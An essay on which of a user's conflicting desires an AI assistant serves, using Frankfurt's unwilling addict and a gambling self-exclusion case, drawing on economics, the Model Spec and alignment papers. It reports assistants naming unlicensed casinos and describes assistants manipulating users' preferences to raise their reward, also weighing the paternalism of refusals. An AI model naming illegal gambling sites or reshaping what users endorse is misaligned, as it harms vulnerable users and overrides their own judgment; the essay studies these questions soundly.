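# The Unwilling Addict and AI Assistance: Which of a User's Desires Should an Assistant Serve?

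## The unwilling addict and the question for AI assistants

In the philosophy of action, the unwilling addict is a person who craves a drug, takes it whenever the craving comes, and wants not to be moved by that craving. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the example in a 1971 essay on what makes someone a person and what it is for a will to be free. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, criticizes the essay at length but counts it among the best-known recent contributions to the philosophy of mind and moral philosophy. The example is relevant to AI assistants because they act on requests, which usually express desires. If the user also wants not to act on the desire behind a request, the instruction to do what the user wants no longer specifies a single course of action.

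### Desires, volitions and the will

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) asks what separates persons from other creatures. He answers that only humans appear to evaluate their own desires and want to have different ones. Other animals also have desires, and some even seem to deliberate.

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as take a drug, place a bet, or go to bed. Frankfurt uses "want" broadly, so that someone can want a thing without feeling anything about it, without knowing that they want it, or while wanting something else much more. Knowing that a person wants to bet is therefore not enough to know how strong the desire is or whether the person will act on it.

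Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for the first-order desire that moves a person to act, or would move them if they acted. Will in this sense differs from intention. Someone may firmly intend to stay sober and drink anyway because the desire to drink was stronger, in which case the desire to drink was their will.

A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt gives the example of a physician who treats people addicted to narcotics and thinks it would help to know what their craving is like. The physician wants to want the drug, but he may have no wish to take it, and he may sensibly make sure that he couldn't if the craving came. Giving him the drug might satisfy none of his desires. An assistant could make a similar mistake by sending a link to an online casino to a novelist who says they would love to feel the pull of a slot machine.

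So a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt says a person has a second-order volition when they want a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act. His example is a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. The man must already have that desire, or he could not coherently want it to move him, but he may still end up acting on a different one. Frankfurt considers second-order volitions, and not second-order desires in general, essential to being a person. He calls a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton".

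### Three addicts

Frankfurt then imagines addicts with the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he thinks might break it. He has conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and to refrain from it, and a second-order volition that the desire to refrain be his will. Frankfurt argues that by forming this volition, the addict makes one desire more truly his own and withdraws from the other, so he can meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. But Frankfurt accepts that both desires are literally the addict's, and that when he takes the drug he does something he himself wants to do. An assistant that treated a user's craving as foreign to the user would go further than Frankfurt does.

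The wanton addict has the same craving as the unwilling addict and may have the same aversion to it, but he has no preference about which of the two prevails. He may plan carefully how to get the drug, yet he never asks whether he wants this desire to move him. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and adds that adults also act wantonly some of the time.

The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

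| | First-order desires | Second-order volition | Desire he acts on | Is his will free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | To take the drug, and to refrain | That the desire to refrain should move him | To take the drug | No, because it is not the will he wants |
| Wanton addict | To take the drug, and perhaps also to refrain | None | To take the drug | No, because he has no volition for his will to match |
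| Willing addict | To take the drug | That the desire to take it should move him | To take the drug | No, because the craving would move him whatever he wanted |

The last row is surprising because the willing addict has the will he wants, yet his will isn't free. For Frankfurt, a person's will is free when they are free to have the will they want, and the willing addict is not. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, teaching notes on the essay from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, his will reflects his volitions but does not depend on them. Frankfurt nevertheless holds that he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", since the craving is also the desire he wants to act on, and that he may be morally responsible for taking it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes acting freely from having free will here. The willing addict acts freely without having a free will, while the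 unwilling addict does neither.

An assistant would not learn very much from knowing that a user is addicted, because willing and unwilling addicts are equally addicted. They differ in whether they endorse the desire they act on. Here, an endorsed desire is a first-order desire that the person wants to be effective, and a disowned craving is a strong first-order desire that the person wants not to be effective.

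Frankfurt doesn't treat the second level as the wiser one. He says in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and that these volitions need not express a moral view. People can also be torn, or deceive themselves, about which desires they want to have. Frankfurt also allows for desires of a third order and higher, and critics including Norris object that this series has no principled stopping point.

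The essay is also about freedom and responsibility, and it doesn't advise a pharmacist, a friend or a software company on what to do when the unwilling addict asks for help getting the drug. It comes closest near the end, with the remark that a person may be morally responsible for what he does of his own free will while someone else is also responsible for his having done it.

### What a record of choices leaves out

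Anyone who builds a system to serve people needs some way to find out what they want, and a cheap one is to watch what they choose. A person's revealed preference is what an observer takes them to prefer because they chose it. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice alone, without any reference to mental states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts. The simplest version of the definition has two parts:

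- X is at least as good as Y for a person if and only if the person chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y.
- The person strictly prefers X to Y if X is at least as good as Y by this test and Y is not at least as good as X.

Each of the three addicts repeatedly chooses between taking the drug and refraining, and each takes it every time. By the definition, taking the drug is therefore at least as good as refraining for each man, and since he never refrains, refraining is not at least as good as taking it. All three therefore strictly prefer the drug, and the unwilling addict prefers it exactly as much as the man who is delighted to be addicted. Because their records of choices are identical, any procedure that uses only these records, however sophisticated, must give the same answer for all three men, no matter how long the records grow.

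A wider record of the addict's behavior would help somewhat, since the unwilling addict might check into a clinic, which the willing addict would never do. But a clinic visit wouldn't prove that he was unwilling. The wanton may also have an aversion to the drug, and on a day when it was stronger than his craving, he might check into the same clinic without caring which desire governed him.

The definition also gives odd results when the evidence is mixed. Suppose an analyst counts going to the clinic as choosing abstinence over the drug, and the relapse a month later as choosing the drug over abstinence. Each option is then at least as good as the other, so the unwilling addict counts as indifferent between them, which badly misdescribes him. An economist could avoid this by treating the two events as choices between different things, or by supposing that the preference changed. The choices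 alone do not determine which description is right.

The same problem arises with recommender systems, the algorithms that decide what people see next on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies Frankfurt's example to these systems and borrows the economist Amartya Sen's point that an observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown then imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at the next for twelve seconds, and lists six possible explanations. For example, he might have enjoyed the video and want more like it, or it might have caught his eye although he thinks such videos are a waste of time. He might also have hate-watched it, or not watched it at all because his spouse had started talking to him. The recommender receives the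 same twelve-second signal in every case. Brown concludes that systems built on such signals cannot track second-order desires, and that a better system could hardly avoid asking users what they want it to recommend.

Some economists would reply that the theory leaves nothing out. On the behaviourist reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, it captures patterns of choice and makes no claim about mental processes, so the three addicts have the same preferences. This position is consistent and may be adequate for predicting how much of a drug people will buy. But it suits an assistant badly, because an assistant acts for a particular person, and the willing and unwilling addicts would want quite different things from it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers revealed preferences as a possible target for AI systems, and the first problem it raises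 is that people have preferences for things that harm them.

An assistant that converses with its users has more information about their desires than a video feed does, because users can tell it which desire they want to act on. It is harder to know what the assistant should do when the same user later asks for the opposite.

### A request at one in the morning

Suppose a user joins a gambling self-exclusion scheme in January, asking in advance to be refused service for a set period, and tells an AI assistant about it. At 1 a.m. one night in March, the user asks the assistant where to bet.

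The British scheme GAMSTOP illustrates the January step. It is free and covers all licensed gambling websites and apps in Great Britain and Northern Ireland. The user picks a minimum exclusion period, six months or longer, and cannot remove the exclusion before it ends. Under such rules, a January exclusion still holds in March. Licensed sites should turn the user away, so an online site that accepts the bet is probably unlicensed. Tupikova (2026), in *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos*, reports a test in which every assistant named at least one such site.

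In Frankfurt's terms, the March request expresses a first-order desire to bet. Joining the scheme seems to express a second-order volition, since the user foresaw the craving and tried to avoid acting on it. But the request doesn't show which of the three addicts the user resembles. The user may still disown the craving and be giving in to it. They may have reconsidered in February and decided that they want gambling in their life. Or they may be tired and not considering whether they want to act on the craving. The assistant can ask, and probably should, although a person with a strong craving has an obvious motive to say that they have changed their mind.

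The first of four possible answers is that the assistant could comply and name somewhere to bet. The user is an adult, and the request is clear and is the most recent evidence of what they want. On this view, the user may set aside the January message without having to justify that decision to software.

The assistant could instead hold the user to the desire they endorse, which, judging by their actions in January, is the desire not to bet. It would then decline to name a site and remind the user of the exclusion. Defenders of this answer will say that refusing is a way of doing what the user wants, because the user set up the exclusion for nights like this one.

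The assistant could also refuse to rank the desires by level. Neither the user's endorsement of the desire not to bet nor the fact that the desire to bet is driving them tonight would automatically decide which one to serve. The assistant would have to consider something else, such as why the user joined the scheme or how much they stand to lose. This approach leaves open whether the assistant would help with the bet.

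Finally, the assistant could try to reduce the harm gambling does without requiring the user to stop. It might warn that any site still open to the user is likely to be unlicensed, suggest limiting the stake or waiting until morning, and offer the number of a support line. It could do all this without deciding which desire is really the user's own.

These answers will sometimes produce the same reply. An assistant that reduces harm and one that holds the user to what they said in January might both refuse to name the casino. Their replies can differ when the facts change. Suppose the user writes back that they have thought about it for a month and now want gambling in their life. This changes nothing for an assistant that serves the present request, because it would have helped anyway. An assistant that serves the endorsed desire has to judge whether the endorsement has really changed. If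 it has, the principle behind the earlier refusal becomes a reason to help. The change matters less for an assistant that reduces harm, since an unlicensed casino can cheat a willing gambler as easily as an unwilling one.

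## The case for serving what the user asks for now

Suppose the user who asks for a betting site at 1 a.m. has disowned the desire to bet. An assistant that helps appears to serve the craving rather than the person. Those who defend helping can reply that a craving is a poor reason to distrust a request. An economic theory of addiction supports this reply by treating addicted people as consistent planners, and a philosophical account does so by treating addictive desires as ordinary desires.

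### Addiction as a consistent plan

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) claim that even strong addictions usually involve "forward-looking maximization with stable preferences", meaning that the person follows a consistent plan to get as much utility as possible over time, even if they care very little about the future. They call this a weak concept of rationality and ask whether someone who largely neglects the future should count as rational at all.

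In the model, a person's utility at any moment depends on their current consumption of the addictive good, c, their consumption of everything else, and a stock S that past consumption of the addictive good has built up. In the simplest version, the stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = c − δS

where δ is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. Consumption adds to the stock, and if the person stops, the stock gradually shrinks towards zero.

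With a harmful addiction, a larger stock of past gambling makes the person worse off overall, so the same amount of gambling satisfies them less than it once did. But it also makes a little extra gambling now more valuable to them. This second effect is necessary for addiction but not sufficient, since a rational person also considers the future harm of adding to the stock. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if consuming more now would lead them to consume more later.

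In a small example with invented numbers, a person either gambles at a steady rate (c = 1) or doesn't gamble (c = 0), and the stock S decays at a rate of δ = 0.5 per year. A long-term gambler's stock settles at S = 2, where 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Ignoring everything else the person consumes, utility per year is c(1 + 2S) − 3S.

| | Utility per year if gambling | Utility per year if not gambling | Gain from gambling |
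|---|---|---|---|
| Has never gambled (S = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Long-term gambler (S = 2) | −1 | −6 | 5 |

The long-term gambler is worse off than someone who has never gambled, whether or not they gamble tonight, but gains five times as much from gambling.

Whether they should quit depends on how much they care about the future. If they quit for good, they lose 6 a year at first, and the loss fades as the stock shrinks. For someone who discounts the future at 20 percent a year, the total loss is 6/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 8.6. Carrying on means losing 1 a year indefinitely, a total of 1/0.2, or 5, so this person does better by continuing to gamble. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the total loss is about 10.9 from quitting and 20 from carrying on, so a more patient gambler should quit.

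The impatient gambler would not take up gambling if they could start over with no stock, because a lifetime of it would be worth about −2.1, compared with 0 for never gambling. Becker and Murphy suggest that temporary events, such as peer pressure in adolescence or the stress of fighting in Vietnam, can leave people with enough stock to keep them addicted afterwards.

The theory can therefore account for regret. The gambler can sincerely wish they had never started and still be right, given their own discount rate, that betting is now their best option. Becker and Murphy argue that people often become addicted because something like a divorce or a death has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from consuming. This was their reply to critics who complained that a theory of this kind portrays addicts as happy. In the example, a refusal that kept the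 gambler from betting would take them from −1 to −6 in the short run.

Some drinkers and smokers say they want to stop but can't. Becker and Murphy compare them to single people who say they want to marry but can't. On their reading, such people will stop once they find a way to raise the long-term benefits of stopping far enough above the short-term losses. Becker and Murphy expect many attempts to fail first, because people don't know in advance which method will suit them. The user's self-exclusion in January could be one of those attempts.

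If the theory is right, an assistant has little reason to refuse for the user's own sake. According to *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, a later economics paper, the model's key normative prediction is likewise that government regulation of addictive goods should depend only on the harm consumers do to others. The paper finds earlier statistical support for the model very fragile, although its own test shows that smokers respond to announced future taxes.

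This result depends partly on the theory's assumption that people always do what maximizes their discounted utility, so a craving can never move them against their own plan. Under that assumption, an unwilling addict who says he doesn't want this desire to move him can only be wishing that quitting were easier. That may be true of many gamblers, but Frankfurt's addict objects to the desire itself as well as to the difficulty of quitting. The gambler in the example also keeps gambling only because they discount the future steeply. If they reject that impatience on reflection, the calculation gives an assistant no reason to act on it.

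### Addictive desires as strong ordinary desires

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu defend compliance's main premise without relying on a model of lifetime planning. Foddy and Savulescu (2010), in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, challenge the idea that addiction reduces self-control. Their positive view consists of three claims:

- We do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying the addictive desire.
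- We do not know whether an addict acts autonomously when using drugs.
- Addictive desires are strong, regular appetites.

The first two claims are only about what we don't know. Foddy and Savulescu add that, if we set aside any bias against lives devoted to pleasure, we should presume that addicts are autonomous until we have evidence otherwise.

Nordenfelt's *On Concepts and Theories of Addiction* describes how Foddy and Savulescu defend their view against two rivals. The first holds that changes in the brain directly cause drug-seeking. Foddy and Savulescu reply that addicts often plan carefully to get their drug, and that other pleasures, including coffee, sex and exercise, activate the same reward pathways. The second holds that addicts lack willpower. In response, they distinguish procedural autonomy, the capacity to process information and choose in line with one's preferences, from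 substantive autonomy, which also requires that the preferences be reasonable. Many everyday choices would fail the substantive test, so they think it unfair to apply it to addicts.

One suggestion is that addicts lack self-control because they don't endorse their desire for the drug. Nordenfelt reports the reply that many addicts do endorse it, and that many have no regrets. This shows that an addicted person need not be unwilling, but it doesn't help much with a user who told the assistant in January that they wanted to stop.

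For that user, the liberal account depends on a reason to doubt the January statement, and the reason it gives is social disapproval. Kennett, Matthews and Snoek (2013), in *Pleasure and Addiction*, report that Foddy and Savulescu distrust what addicts say about their own helplessness, because admitting to using a drug for enjoyment invites condemnation. A gambler who disowns the desire to bet may similarly be saying what other people expect to hear. If so, an assistant that held the gambler to that statement would be enforcing other people's disapproval of gambling while believing it was respecting the gambler's own values. This is probably the liberal account's best argument for compliance.

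Kennett and colleagues think the distrust goes too far. They interviewed 69 people about addiction and what they valued, and the interviewees talked readily about pleasure. Most valued the pleasure of the drug without valuing an addicted life, and described the pleasure as fading over time. One said, "I love using. I just don't like the shit that comes with it." The remark is evidence against the idea that shame prevents honest answers. But it also fits the case for compliance quite well, since the speaker objects to the consequences of using and seems content with the desire.

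Savulescu (2010) applies the account to more than drugs, arguing in *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction* that addictions to heroin, gambling, sugar and the internet all involve the brain's reward system and differ only in degree. Replying in the comments, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks why the extreme end of a continuum can't be a disease, and points to addicts who suffer severe pain, shakes and delusions when they abstain. The exchange suggests that a view designed for moderate cases may fit severe ones badly, though an assistant doesn't have to settle what counts as a disease.

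*Addiction and autonomy* (2006), an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, deals with a situation closer to the assistant's. It asks whether people addicted to heroin can consent to a prescription for it, and concludes that they can when sober, as they are likely to be when they approach researchers. The paper argues that an outside force removes autonomy only if it is irresistible, and that heroin doesn't exert such a force. It also denies that wanting something harmful is evidence of compulsion.

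Frankfurt stipulates that his addicts' craving is irresistible. A defender of compliance can therefore accept everything he says about the unwilling addict but deny that the user at 1 a.m. is in the same condition. Others dispute the claim about real addicts. According to *An ethical defense of safer supply*, the philosopher Louis Charland holds that addiction replaces a person's stable values with an inflated concern for the drug, so that they can't rationally assess the risks of a heroin prescription.

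Even if the user can consent, that doesn't mean the assistant should help. *Addiction and autonomy* allows objections based on harm and paternalism, and rules out only those based on a supposed lack of free will. Savulescu also accepts that addicts may have poor self-control and act imprudently, and thinks we should help them lead better lives or realize their goals. An assistant could agree with both and still decline to name a casino because the user was about to gamble their rent money.

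A more basic objection is that the case for compliance confuses what people want with what they value. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preference orderings mix values with addictions, impulse purchases and social pressure. Economists can exclude choices made under addiction, but Edelman and colleagues note that they then need a judgment from outside their theory about which conditions disqualify a choice. They conclude that AI systems need a richer account of values. Foddy and Savulescu would see a danger in relying on that outside judgment, because it can introduce a bias against pleasure.

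### OpenAI's appeal to autonomy

OpenAI doesn't want its models to judge what users ask for. Its Model Spec is a public document that describes how the models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it. The company aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If they used the company's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company says it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom too much for that.

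OpenAI's models are supposed to follow a chain of command that covers OpenAI, developers who build products on the models, and users. When instructions conflict, the one with higher authority prevails. Users can't override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, but they can override many defaults. For example, a user who asks the model to insult them as a joke should generally get what they asked for.

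Under this scheme, a model would need a rule or instruction to justify refusing to name a betting site. Some of the hard rules concern breaking the law, which might exclude an unlicensed casino. But such a rule would apply whether or not the user had disowned the craving.

OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer goes straight to the plan and mentions heavy regulation and a competitive market, while the answer that breaks the rules begins with ethical questions for the founder to consider. So the user doesn't have to justify a legal aim before getting help, even when the product is addictive.

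The tobacco example is of limited use for the user at 1 a.m., because the founder hasn't disowned the wish to start the company, and any unwanted cravings will belong to the customers. An assistant that asks the founder for an ethical justification introduces a moral concern the founder never raised, while one that mentions the January exclusion repeats the user's own concern. OpenAI doesn't discuss addiction or users who reject their own desires, so its explanation doesn't settle which of the two requests a model should follow.

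The company separately commits to optimizing responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" implies that people may choose to keep using a product without benefiting from it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a person's choice settles what is good for them. A defender of compliance can still accept the commitment, since a company can consistently refuse to cultivate a craving while answering requests from people who already have one.

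### The request in January

Even if a craving doesn't discredit the user's request in March, the user also made a clear request in January, when they were just as much an adult. If the assistant should respect strong ordinary desires without demanding a justification, it should respect the desire to stop gambling in the same way. The liberal account provides no reason to give the later request priority.

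The theory of rational addiction has particular trouble explaining the user's self-exclusion in January. A person with stable preferences and a consistent plan gains nothing by asking others to refuse their bets, because they will turn down a bet whenever that is the better choice. Becker and Murphy contrast their theory with accounts in which a nonaddictive personality makes commitments, such as joining Alcoholics Anonymous, to weaken an addictive one. They could treat self-exclusion as they treat a smoking clinic, as a method that might make quitting less painful. But then the assistant would undermine the user's chosen method by naming a casino, unless the user had abandoned that method.

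Defenders of compliance will say that the user's latest informed request revokes the earlier one. People can ordinarily cancel their own instructions, and by March the user has had two months' experience of exclusion that they lacked in January. OpenAI has used a similar rule for conflicting instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Model Spec, summarizes the order of priority within one level of authority as explicit instructions over implicit ones, then later instructions over earlier ones. Both of the user's requests are explicit, so the one from March would take priority.

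The request has to be informed, so before complying, the assistant should check that the user remembers the exclusion and knows that a site that accepts the bet is probably unlicensed. If the user still wants the name of a site, the defender thinks the assistant should give it.

This reply is convincing if the user reconsidered in February and now wants to gamble, but much less so if they still disown the craving as they type. The January request was about how to treat requests like the one in March. If every later request to bet cancels it, it has an effect only on nights when the user doesn't ask to bet and so doesn't need it. The defender can accept this and leave binding restrictions to schemes such as GAMSTOP. But then the assistant couldn't offer a kind of help that some adults would freely choose, even though the main appeal of compliance was that it let adults choose for themselves.

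## The case for serving the desire the user endorses

A week after announcing that they are quitting, a smoker asks a friend for a cigarette. If the smoker still wants to quit and hates the craving, a friend who hands one over grants the request but serves the desire that the smoker is trying to overcome. Defenders of serving the endorsed desire think an assistant makes the same mistake if it names a casino for a user who disowns the desire to bet.

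Proponents start from the purpose of an assistant, which is to act for the user. At 1 a.m. the user wants to bet and also wants not to, and the assistant can't serve both desires. Only the user's second-order volition is about which desire should move them, so only it bears directly on the assistant's choice. An assistant that follows whichever desire is stronger at the moment settles the conflict in a way the user has already rejected. It also adds little, because someone with a strong craving can find a casino on their phone without its help.

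An assistant that refuses to help an unwilling gambler gamble is applying the user's own standard, though the refusal may look paternalistic. Paternalism usually means overriding people's choices for their own good, by a standard they may not share. One assistant might refuse because it considers gambling unwise, and another because this user doesn't want to be moved by the desire to gamble. Both would refuse the unwilling gambler, but only the second would help a willing one.

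The defense works only if the user really holds the standard and still holds it in March. Someone who disowns gambling out of shame may not really hold it. Asking for a casino in March doesn't show that the user now approves of wanting one, though defenders of compliance say that the March request cancels the one from January. A user who writes "I hate that I'm doing this, just tell me" has made a new request without changing what they endorse.

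### Preferences about preferences

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey brought Frankfurt's idea into the theory of choice in a 1974 paper, *Preference among Preferences*. An ordinary preference compares two outcomes. Jeffrey let people compare preferences as well. If B stands for betting and N for not betting, his approach describes the user like this:

- B pref N
- (N pref B) pref (B pref N)

The first line means that the user prefers betting. The second means that the user would rather have the opposite preference.

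A critic can object that the second line is irrational. Preferring to bet makes the user more likely to bet, so anyone who prefers betting, all things considered, should be glad to have that preference. The best reply is probably that a craving can move people without reflecting what they prefer all things considered. If so, the user is rational, but the first line misdescribes the craving, and Frankfurt's vocabulary of desires fits the case better than Jeffrey's vocabulary of preferences.

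Amartya Sen reached a similar idea from within economics. In the 1977 article *Rational Fools*, Sen criticized economists for using one ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, choices and view of what should be done, and asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Sen's alternative was to let people rank whole preference rankings. Such a ranking can carry more information than a yes or no about endorsement. For example, a user might prefer most to have no interest in gambling, next to want a small bet on Saturdays, and least to want to gamble every night. An assistant that knew this would also know the user's second-best outcome. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, looks for versions of the revealed preference axiom that are consistent with Sen's critique and don't require people to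 maximize utility consistently.

In *Preference Pollution*, the economist David George (2001) uses these ideas to argue that markets ignore people's desires about their desires and so worsen the problem of unwanted ones. Gambling is one of the book's cases. A casino's advertising, for example, may give someone a desire to bet that they would rather not have. The casino earns money from the bets and pays nothing for creating the unwanted desire. Because every bet is a voluntary exchange, an economist who counts only first-order preferences will find nothing wrong.

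George also answers the objection that the series of higher-order desires has no principled stopping point. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), George's answer is that first-order preferences are usually the ones that change. Even if second-order preferences change too, we can still judge whether a person is better off, as long as the two don't change together. If the user's craving to gamble grew between January and March while their opposition to it stayed the same, they are worse off by their own standard. If they came to want gambling more and to approve of wanting it, George's method gives no clear answer, because both levels changed together.

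### Endorsement in alignment research

Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values, has faced the same question. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind compares several things an AI system could follow. The last column shows how each would apply to the 1 a.m. request.

| What the assistant follows | A problem Gabriel raises | Likely reply |
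|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A system may take them too literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for | Names a site |
| Expressed intentions | People can intend irrational or harmful things | Names a site that will take the bet |
| Revealed preferences | People prefer some things that harm them | Names a site, if the user usually bets |
| Informed preferences | A rational, informed person can still have self-destructive aims | Depends on what the user would want if rational and informed |
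| Interests | Something can be good for a person without being morally permissible | Probably declines, even for a willing gambler |

Gabriel favors a further option, alignment with moral principles, partly because principles can combine a person's directions with objective limits.

Informed preferences come closest to endorsed desires, but they are hypothetical, so someone has to work out what the user would want with better information and reasoning. A second-order volition is an attitude the user already has, and an assistant can ask about it. That supports the claim that refusing to serve a desire the user doesn't endorse isn't paternalistic. But people can endorse desires because of false beliefs. A user who is sure they have a system for beating roulette may fully endorse the desire to play, and an assistant that follows endorsement alone will help them.

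Alignment researchers often call preferences about one's own preferences "meta-preferences". Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, give the example of people who have racist or sexist instincts but don't want them. They argue that any account of idealized preferences already relies on meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life, rather than after calm reflection, as is commonly supposed. If that is right, an assistant can't favor the January user merely for being calmer. It needs some sign that this user wants their calmer judgments to prevail, and joining a self-exclusion scheme is quite a good one.

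Franklin and colleagues add in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. Someone who loves poker and vaguely thinks they should play less differs from someone who has tried everything to stop, and an assistant that refused them both would misunderstand the first.

Carroll and colleagues begin with a case very close to the user's. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. They represent the problem with a reward function, a formula that scores what an AI system does. The scores depend on θ (theta), which stands for the person's cognitive state, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Because θ changes over time, and the system can help change it, a designer has to choose whose scores count:

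- If the scores come from Alice as she was at the start, the assistant keeps refusing. It may also hold her to her old preferences after a genuine change of mind.
- If they come from Alice as she is at each moment, the assistant can gain by making her easier to please. In another of the paper's examples, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time, when he objects, and +100 each time after that, when he is a believer. Over three rounds the total is +100, so it pays to convert him. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this, and OpenAI's promise not to optimize for "non-beneficial time-on-site" would rule out one version of it.
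- If they come from Alice as she is at the end, the assistant has "carte blanche" to influence her, because her earlier objections don't count at all.

Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant trained to maximize the future satisfaction of a user named Alice. It learns to soothe her worries about her health and support her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied and endorses what it did. This is a serious problem for the view that assistants should serve endorsed desires, since an assistant could meet that standard by changing what the user endorses. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

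Defenders therefore need a rule about how an endorsement may come about. Franklin and colleagues suggest one source for it in "preference-change preferences", which are preferences about how one's preferences form. On one account they describe, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable ways to change someone's preferences, while learning and deliberate "character planning" are acceptable. Joining a self-exclusion scheme looks like character planning. If an assistant talked the user out of their objection to gambling so that it could help them bet, the user could reasonably reject the new endorsement as a product of manipulation.

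It is still unclear why endorsement should matter so much, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) offer a possible explanation in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons. They think a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant rather than simply match the user's preferences. A good assistant understands that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. Perhaps the user joined the scheme to save for a house or to stop lying to their partner. The user still has those reasons at 1 a.m., even if they aren't thinking about them.

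On this account, the desire not to bet has authority because it comes from what the user cares about. But the account also limits what an assistant can do to serve that desire. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to respect people's autonomy, admit uncertainty about what they value and let their values change. An assistant that treated the values the user held in January as permanent would also fail this standard.

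### The reflective endorsement constraint

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn endorsement into a mathematical condition. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Frankfurt's higher-order preferences belong to the identity layer. An AI system should try to improve the user's well-being, but only in ways that meet several constraints. One of these is reflective endorsement, which uses the following symbols:

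- t is a point in time. In the user's case, t = 0 is in January, and T is the end date at which the evaluation takes place.
- x_t is the state of the world at time t, including the user's bank balance and exclusion.
- θ_t is the user's preferences at time t, in all their layers. It includes both the craving and the desire to stop.
- b_t is what the user believes about the world, such as that a site is licensed.
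- a_t is the assistant's action, such as naming the site.
- m_t is the way the interaction is set up, such as whether the app shows the user their January message first.
- τ (tau) is the trajectory, the whole sequence of these things from January to T.
- D_refl(τ; θ_T) is how dissatisfied the user would be with that trajectory, judging by their preferences at T. It is high if they would prefer some readily available change to what happened.
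- J_refl(τ) is the cost that the constraint limits. In this version it simply equals D_refl(τ; θ_T).
- ε_refl (epsilon) is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

The constraint is

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

The assistant may act in a certain way only if the user, looking back from the end date, wouldn't be too unhappy about how things went. This differs from asking what the user endorses at 1 a.m., because the user may disown the craving then and feel differently by the end date.

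The choice of T can therefore change the verdict. Suppose we measure dissatisfaction from 0 to 10 and tolerate at most 3. The numbers below are invented.

| End date T | If the assistant names a site | If the assistant declines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. that night | 1, because the user is winning. Allowed | 7, because the user is angry about the refusal. Not allowed |
| Noon the next day | 9, because the user has lost the rent money. Not allowed | 0, because the user is relieved. Allowed |
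| Five years later | 1, because the user gambles regularly and now approves of it. Allowed | 0, because the user no longer gambles and is glad. Allowed |

The first two rows have opposite answers. In the last row, each reply leads to a person who approves of it, so the assistant can't use the constraint to choose between them.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that reflective endorsement is "horizon-relative". They mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a period, but use a fixed end date for simplicity. A period that included both 2 a.m. and noon could take the morning's regret into account, but someone would still have to choose when it began and ended.

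Their other constraints help only partly. One limits how far a system may shift the user's preferences from a baseline, which could stop an assistant from gradually turning the user into a contented gambler. But Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient for addiction, where a person's preferences may already be becoming more harmful. Another constraint limits conflict between the layers of preference. Its formal version measures only how much the layers disagree, so a willing addict would score well, and an assistant could satisfy the constraint by weakening either the craving or the user's objection to it.

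A more promising solution is to let the user choose T. If the user's exclusion lasts six months, it ends in July, and the assistant could consider what the user will think then. Carroll and colleagues describe a further safeguard from debates about nudging, which means steering people's choices without forbidding any options. Under one proposal, a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a nudge can manipulate people into approving of it, and suggests that they should approve both before and after. The user would then have to approve in both January and July.

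At 1 a.m. in March, though, the assistant can only predict what the user will think in July. If the user says that night that they hate the craving, this is probably better evidence than any forecast.

### Reminding, declining and obstructing

An assistant that serves the endorsed desire could remind the user of it, decline to help satisfy the craving, or obstruct the bet. The argument supports declining to help.

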